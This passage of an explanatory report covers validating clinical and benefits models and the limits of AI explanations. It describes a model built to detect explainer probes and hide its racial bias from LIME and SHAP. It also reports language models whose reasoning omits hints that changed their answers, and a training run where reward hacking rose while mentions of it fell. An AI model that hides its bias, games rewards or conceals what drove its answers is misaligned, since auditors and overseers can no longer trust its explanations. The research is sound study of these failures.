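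The sites still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed far more cases. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, depending on the site.

These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before their blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

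Wong and colleagues also point out that a deployed model can influence the data researchers use to judge it. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order these, which would make the alert look correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. The hospitals could have avoided this problem by first running the model without showing anyone its scores, but they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

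### Monitoring for drift

A model that passes all these tests can become less suitable within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first Epic model as COVID-19 arrived. Between the third week before each health system's first case and the third week after, the number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

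The study didn't measure the model's accuracy, so this doesn't prove that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may have been right. But the number of alerts was available immediately, while it takes longer to establish who had sepsis. A sudden change in a model's inputs or outputs is a good reason to investigate, even before anyone knows whether the model is making more mistakes.

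Changes in the error rate are harder to detect because someone has to find out the right answers. Suppose the benefits agency rechecks 200 random decisions a month. At an error rate of 10%, it would find about 20 mistakes, but the number would vary by chance. If it investigated whenever it found 28 or more, it would have a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate then rose to 14%, it would have about an even chance of noticing in any given month and a nearly 80% chance of noticing within two months. In those two months, the model would make about 800 more wrong decisions than at the old rate.

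With a larger sample, the agency would detect the change sooner. A sample of 200 would also include only about 40 self-employed claimants, too few to conclude much about that group, so the agency might deliberately recheck more of their claims.

### Does requiring validation reduce harm?

The studies above show that validation finds faults, but it reduces harm only if someone acts on the findings, which doesn't always happen. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first Epic sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. The model may work better at some of them than it did at Michigan, but Wong and colleagues also say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally.

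The most direct evidence on validation requirements comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), which requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't require a prospective test on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the older product may never have had a rigorous clinical test either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for half of the devices at the time of approval. Fewer than a third of these studies gave results by sex, and only 2% involved randomised trials.

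Researchers can compare how often manufacturers recall devices with and without clinical studies. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, some of them several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it.

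A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It covered 903 devices and how long each had been on the market. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But after also accounting for other features, such as whether the product was software alone or software built into a machine, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty around both estimates was much larger than the difference between them.

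Much of the original difference may therefore reflect the kind of product. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of the software-only products. Testing a model on more patients wouldn't prevent recalls caused by hardware faults, such as a faulty cable. Ren and colleagues still conclude that missing information about clinical studies is associated with a higher risk of recall. They counted a link as evidence of higher risk if it had at least an 80% probability of being real, which is a low bar.

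Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company that monitors its products carefully may recall more of them, while a device that nobody checks could keep giving wrong results without being recalled. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products are more widely used, so customers report more faults.

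Neither study can show what would happen if the FDA required clinical validation of every device. Companies that test voluntarily may be more careful in other ways, and a company that tests only because it has to might choose an easy test. Stronger evidence would come from comparing harm to patients before and after a new requirement, ideally one that took effect at different times for different products. The regulators behind the bank guidance, SR 26-2, say they based it on supervisory experience and industry feedback, but they give no figures on whether banks that validate thoroughly lose less money or treat customers better.

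Validation probably still makes some difference. If a hospital tests a model, finds that it misses two-thirds of sepsis cases and decides not to buy it, the hospital avoids whatever harm the model would have done. But it's uncertain how often a legal requirement to validate models would lead to that decision rather than only a report.

### The cost of waiting

Validation takes time, and delaying a useful model can harm people. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. If a model helps doctors treat patients earlier, an additional year of testing could lead to deaths that the model would have prevented. Smaller organisations may also struggle to pay for validation. The OCC clarified in 2025 that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models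 every year.

Whether it is worth waiting for validation depends on how likely the model is to be bad and how long a bad model would stay in use. Suppose the agency's caseworkers get 15% of the 10,000 monthly claims wrong. A good model would get 10% wrong, preventing 500 errors a month, and a bad one would get 20% wrong, adding 500. If the model is good, spending six months on validation would lead to 3,000 errors that the model would have prevented. If the model is bad and nobody would otherwise notice for two years, validation would prevent 12,000 errors. If validation always identifies a bad model, waiting is worthwhile when there is more than a 20% chance that the model is bad.

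Good monitoring weakens the case for long testing before release. If the agency would notice a bad model and withdraw it within two months, releasing it immediately would risk only 1,000 additional errors. Six months of testing beforehand would then be worthwhile only if the model was more than 75% likely to be bad. This favours a short test followed by a limited release with close monitoring, as SR 26-2 allows in urgent cases. This approach works less well when errors do irreversible damage, or when the right answer isn't known for years.

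Some validation causes little delay. The Michigan researchers used records of past hospital stays, and a hospital could do the same before it switches a model on. The agency could run its model for a month without showing caseworkers the output, let them decide claims as usual, and then investigate the cases where the output differed from their decisions. As another compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that regulators clear a device for a limited time and let the clearance lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Patients would get useful devices sooner, and the manufacturer would have a strong reason to finish the tests.

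## Do explanations show how a model reached its decision?

Most explanations show only part of how a model reached its decision, and some are misleading. The main exception is a model simple enough for a person to read, because its rules are the explanation. Methods for explaining complex models often contradict one another, and researchers have built a racist model that looked harmless when explained with two popular methods. The reasoning that language models write out often omits things that changed their answers.

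### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose the benefits agency's model refuses a woman's claim. Depending on the model, the agency could give her one of these explanations:

- *A readable model.* If the model is simple enough, the agency can show her the model itself. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, list several suitable types. They include decision trees and generalised additive models, which score each piece of information separately and add up the scores. A caseworker could work through her claim by hand and arrive at the same refusal.
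- *A feature attribution.* A feature is a piece of information that the model uses, such as income or rent. An attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the decision.
- *A counterfactual.* This is a change that would have altered the decision, such as "with an income £40 a month lower, the claim would have passed".
- *Written reasoning.* A language model can write a chain of thought, a series of steps that leads up to its answer.

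LIME and SHAP are the best-known attribution methods. They work on almost any model because they need only its outputs. According to Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. For the woman's claim, it would work like this:

1. *Make altered copies.* LIME adds random noise to her income, rent and other details to create many slightly different claims.
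2. *Run the model.* It records the model's prediction for each copy.
3. *Weight the copies.* Those most similar to her real claim count most.
4. *Fit a formula.* It finds a simple weighted sum of the features that roughly reproduces the predictions. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises:

Σ π(x′)[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an altered claim, f is the model, π is the weight for similarity and Ω is a penalty for using many features. The formula only has to match the model near this one claim, so it might be useless for the next claimant.

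SHAP solves the same kind of equation but makes its copies by treating some of the features as missing and filling in their values from a set of background cases. Its choice of π makes the results Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint outcome among the players who produced it.

### A Shapley attribution with two features

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a claimant isn't entitled to a benefit. Feature A is a recent change of address, and feature B is income from several employers. The predicted risk is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B and 0.60 with both. For a claimant with both, the Shapley method divides the rise of 0.50 between A and B by adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the predicted risk.

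| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which add up to the whole rise. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) calls this local accuracy, one of three properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The other two are that a missing feature receives zero, and that a feature's attribution can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With 20 features there are about a million combinations, so SHAP usually tries only a sample of them.

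A's share is 0.30, but if the same claimant hadn't moved, the predicted risk would be 0.40 lower, at 0.20. The share is smaller because A and B together raise the predicted risk by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method gives half of this extra amount to each. The shares would also change if the agency compared the claimant with a typical refused applicant instead of someone with neither feature.

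The attribution describes the model and can't show what causes people to lose their entitlement. Perhaps people who separate from a partner often move house and forget to report that their household has changed. The model would then have learned a real pattern, but moving doesn't make anyone ineligible, and the agency wouldn't reduce wrong claims by persuading people not to move.

Counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that several can be true of the same decision and the agency can choose which to give. If it refuses every claim with a predicted risk of 0.50 or more, it could truthfully tell the claimant that the claim would have passed without the change of address, or that it would have passed with a single employer. Anyone can check either statement by running the model on the altered claim, but the agency could give only the one that is easier to defend. *Feature Attributions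 and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) warns that a dishonest developer can manipulate counterfactuals as well as attributions.

### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Nobody has a correct explanation of a complex model to compare others with, so researchers usually look for signs that an explanation must be wrong. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. If a map reflects what the model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. They used two tests:

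- *Randomise the weights.* A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. The researchers replaced these with random numbers, one layer after another, and drew a new map each time.
- *Randomise the labels.* They trained a copy of the model on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the training images but could only guess at new ones. They then compared its maps with those of the properly trained model.

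The Gradients and GradCAM methods passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A neat outline of a bird looks convincing, so Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame some of these failures on the test images. Many of the photographs show a single object in the middle, so even a good method might highlight it whether or not the model has been trained. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the object from one group. Guided BackProp then passed the test, highlighting both objects for an untrained model but only the espresso for the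 trained one.

This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help a doctor who looks at ordinary images and gets much the same map whether or not the model has learned anything. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, as Yona and Greenfeld point out. A map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong things.

### When explanation methods disagree

Applying several explanation methods to the same decision can also reveal unreliable explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

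The researchers then compared six methods. One test used a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, there were some defendants for whom the features one method ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the words they ranked as most important. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both treated patches of the image as features.

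Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. Some calculate the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP replaces the feature's value. But a refused claimant who receives a letter listing the "main reasons" won't know which of these was measured. If LIME ranks her rent first and SHAP ranks her working hours first, the agency's choice of software determines which documents she collects for her appeal.

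When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the explanations less confusing, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

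### Models built to hide their bias

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit the way LIME and SHAP work. These methods create altered copies of a case, and the copies often look unlike real cases. For example, random noise might produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work history. A model that can recognise the copies can treat them differently from real cases, much as some diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test.

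The researchers used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. They started with a racist model that rated every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. They then combined it with a detector trained to distinguish real records from altered copies. The combined model used race to rate records that the detector classified as real, and an invented feature unrelated to race to rate those it classified as copies.

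The version built to fool LIME made the same decision as the racist model for every new defendant, but LIME ranked the invented feature first in every case. SHAP was harder to fool. The version built for it matched the racist model in only 91% of decisions, and SHAP ranked the invented feature first in 84% of cases.

Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and got nearly identical results. They mostly used the original code, so their work is stronger evidence that the original calculations were correct than that the results apply to other models. They also multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP scores together. The combination resisted the existing attacks better, but they didn't test it against a model designed to fool it.

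Other repairs deal with the unrealistic copies. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) proposes generating copies that look more like the training data, which makes them harder to recognise as copies. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a way to detect the attack and correct the explanation, and finds SHAP easier to defend than LIME. That paper doesn't cover a developer who uses the disguise only some of the time.

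An honest supplier has no reason to build such a model, so these experiments don't show that ordinary explanations hide bias. They matter when an auditor can't assume that the supplier is honest. A simpler test for that auditor is to compare the model's decisions for different groups. This would have exposed the disguised model, which still rated real defendants by race.

### Should important decisions use readable models?

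In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. In Slack and colleagues' summary, she objected that explanations added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations instead of the model's own calculation.

A simple explanation of a complex model must differ from it somewhere. If it matched the model on every claim, the agency could discard the model and use the explanation to make decisions. Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement between explanation methods was similar or worse when the model was a neural network rather than logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model.

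The usual objection to readable models is that they are sometimes less accurate. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models such as deep neural networks often perform better, which is why people want to explain them. Suppose the agency's current model gets 10% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong and a readable one would get 11% wrong, or 100 more a month. The readable model would reduce errors overall only if reading it helped staff and claimants correct over 100 more mistakes a month than they do now.

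A simpler model may also lose little or no accuracy. In the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected for leakage, complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. For records with a few dozen meaningful features, an agency should train both kinds of model and compare them on its own cases before deciding that it needs the complex one. Images and free text are harder, because most readers could not make sense of a rule about individual pixels.

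Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because features are correlated. For example, a points system that penalises recent changes of address might disadvantage refugees even if it doesn't use nationality.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

A chain of thought looks like the most complete explanation of all, since the model seems to be thinking aloud. Researchers test it by planting something that changes the model's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are public:

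1. *Ask normally.* Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions.
2. *Add a hint.* It answered each question again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it.
3. *Find the changed answers.* Young kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. *Read the reasoning.* Software checked whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged the hint.

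The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases with a written hint, according to another language model used as a judge. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method first searched for telltale words and used a panel of three models only when it found none. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

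| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data labelled as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

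The professor hint shows why the methods differ so much. A model that mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds would pass the word search and could still fail with the judge. The judge's stricter standard is more useful to a caseworker, because reasoning can mention an influence in passing without showing how much it mattered.

The lowest figure, for the hint about a previous answer, may be an underestimate. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and a chance switch to the hinted answer would count as a failure to acknowledge the hint. This hint changed the answer in only about 11% of runs, so chance switches could make up a larger share of its cases than for the other hints.

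Users often see even less than these figures suggest, because many models keep their reasoning separate from the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint at all. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

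The hints were artificial, and the test can detect only influences that researchers plant. An agency could run a similar test on old claims by adding a note that a colleague suspects fraud, or by changing the claimant's name. If the decision changes, the agency has found an influence, whether or not the model's explanation mentions it.

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research in which written reasoning often failed tests of faithfulness and repeated refinement brought only modest improvements. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic, describing training methods that push models to write steps that affect the answer, including a 2025 method that also improved results on mathematics problems. It recommends that researchers who use written reasoning as evidence should test whether it is faithful and report the result.

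### When training punishes what a model admits

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google wanted to penalise such hacks but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

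The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more figures from Google's safety report, which show that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone judging the run by its written reasoning would have concluded that hacking was becoming much rarer.

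In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. A supplier that trained a benefits model to write reasons that reviewers approve of could create the same problem, because the model might learn to leave out reasons they would object to.

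## Do explanations help people catch errors or contest decisions?

Explanations help people catch errors when they make an answer easier to check, but many that researchers have tested don't do this. Some make reviewers more likely to accept an output whether it is right or wrong. People affected by automated decisions have a legal right to reasons in some cases, but it's uncertain how often those reasons help overturn a wrong decision.

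### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in several early experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was much better at the task than the people were. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their score. In one of these experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time.

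Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88%, which was not significantly different.

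The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A person wrote the explanations for the logic questions, giving a short argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so participants sometimes read a competent argument for an incorrect answer. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, which may have led them to rely on it less.

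The researchers also tried an AI that argued for both possible answers when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often in those cases but weren't significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because it's easier to suspect that an answer is wrong than to find a better one.

An explanation that persuades reviewers without helping them spot errors has the same effect as telling them to override the model less. It could make the benefits agency more accurate overall, because reviewers would overturn fewer correct decisions, but it could also lead them to correct fewer wrongful refusals.

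### A model that people could read

A readable model avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but people may still overlook its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions. Some also saw the formula, which added up an amount for each feature. The model used either two features or eight.

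People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and didn't account for how few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

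Information overload seems to explain the disadvantage of seeing the model's formula. In the last experiment, that disadvantage almost disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. People also corrected the model better when they had estimated every price before knowing there would be a model.

These participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee, and a professional valuer would probably notice the three bathrooms. But a caseworker with 58 seconds per claim could easily miss an equally unusual detail. For the benefits agency, a note such as "this claimant has four employers, which is rare in the training data" might be more useful than the model's full formula.

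### Heat maps over the wrong part of the X-ray

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let professionals notice when a model is using the wrong information. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

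University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas of the image that had influenced the model's prediction. For this biased model, the maps could highlight bones instead of lungs, because bone density reveals age.

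| AI's help | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, which could easily be due to chance. The true effect might be anywhere from slight harm to a gain of 7 points, so the study doesn't prove that the maps were useless. But the test favoured the maps, because the fault they revealed was gross. To benefit from a map, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, realise that a bright collarbone is a bad sign, and then make the diagnosis without the model. Even a map that highlights the lungs doesn't establish that the patient has pneumonia.

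Other medical results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding maps of the important areas raised it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant further improvement. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affect performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

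In a meta-analysis of studies from many fields, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2024) similarly found that people performed better with AI that provided explanations, but that the explanations weren't the main reason. Buyers should therefore check whether a supplier's study compared people using an explained AI with people using no AI, because most of the benefit in such a study may have come from the predictions. A later and larger meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), still describes the findings of individual studies as inconsistent.

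### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

These mixed results may arise because people check an output when checking seems worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that many explanations fail because studying them takes about as much work as doing the task. If reading the AI's explanation takes as long as reading the original passage, people may as well do the task themselves or trust the AI.

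A simplified version of the idea fits in one line. Let e be the chance that the output is wrong, B the value to the reviewer of catching an error, and C the cost of a check that always finds it. Checking is worthwhile if:

eB > C

Suppose a caseworker considers catching an error worth 20 minutes of effort. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a check is worthwhile if it takes less than 2 minutes. An explanation that cuts the check from 5 minutes to 1 would make checking worthwhile, but one that cuts it to 4 would not. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, the limit drops to 24 seconds, so explanations of more accurate models have to make checking even quicker.

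Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five maze studies with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but were tedious to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors very easy to see. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion in that version, but only 15 people saw it.

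People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right, as the account predicts. Money may matter less to professionals, since a bonus made no significant difference to the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

Mazes are an unusually favorable test of explanations because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Every wrong suggestion in the experiment also had a visible fault. Few real decisions allow such proof. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could read its sources, but they often gave up a right answer when a source merely seemed to support a wrong one.

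The results still suggest that, in general, an explanation helps when it lets the reader verify the answer with less effort. Suppose the agency's model rejects a woman because her income is too high. An attribution of 0.30 to "income" gives the caseworker nothing to check. If the explanation is instead "£1,420 in March, from the payslip on page 3", the caseworker can compare it with the file in a few seconds and might see that the payslip belongs to the woman's husband.

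Even if the model had relied on something else, the note could help the caseworker check whether the decision was right. Faithfulness matters more for finding out whether the model discriminates. If the model had really used the woman's postcode, a correct payslip would justify this refusal, but the caseworker would miss a fault that could affect other people.

### Explanations written by language models

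Language models can write an explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested explanations in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning significantly increased how often people made the wrong decision after a wrong AI suggestion, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

A medical experiment had more encouraging results overall. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others got one of three kinds of help from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

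Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures do little to support that conclusion. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 30.4% of cases if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25% to 31% if they saw the diagnosis alone. The reasoning doesn't seem to have made wrong answers easier to spot. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The reasoning still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right, so it may also have helped radiologists accept correct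 diagnoses.

The list of five diagnoses did worst on this measure, although doctors use such lists to avoid fixing on one idea too early. Radiologists adopted the model's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A list of alternatives may look like evidence that somebody has already considered them. With only 20 cases, a few persuasive mistakes could have greatly affected these percentages.

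The verification account suggests that the benefits agency would do better to ask a language model to quote the rule it applied and link each fact to a document than to ask it for a convincing argument. The caseworker would still have to open the documents, and the model might leave out the one that mattered.

### What people are entitled to be told

A claimant may be better able than a caseworker to check a decision because she knows her own circumstances, but she first needs to know what the decision was based on.

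The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the main question in the case was what that phrase means.

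In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) recognised a "genuine right to an explanation". It was the Court's first judgment to do so, according to *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025). The organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in an automated decision, so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

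The words "actually applied" matter because attribution methods only approximate a complex model. An organisation that sends out reasons generated by LIME may not be describing the procedure that produced the decision. A counterfactual avoids this problem, although the organisation can still choose which counterfactual to give.

Companies can't refuse access to information just by claiming it is a trade secret. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that a company must give the information it claims is protected to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected national rules that automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

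The main gap is that this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if a caseworker genuinely weighs the model's output against other evidence, the claimant may not have this right.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover more of those cases. It lets people ask a deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article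 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. Because the right depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, claimants probably can't rely on it before those rules start to apply in December 2027.

American law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually used, even if its model is complicated. But the official commentary on the rule lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short or how much it mattered.

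| Law | Decisions covered | What the organisation must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Which personal data it used, and how |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without AI | The specific principal reasons |

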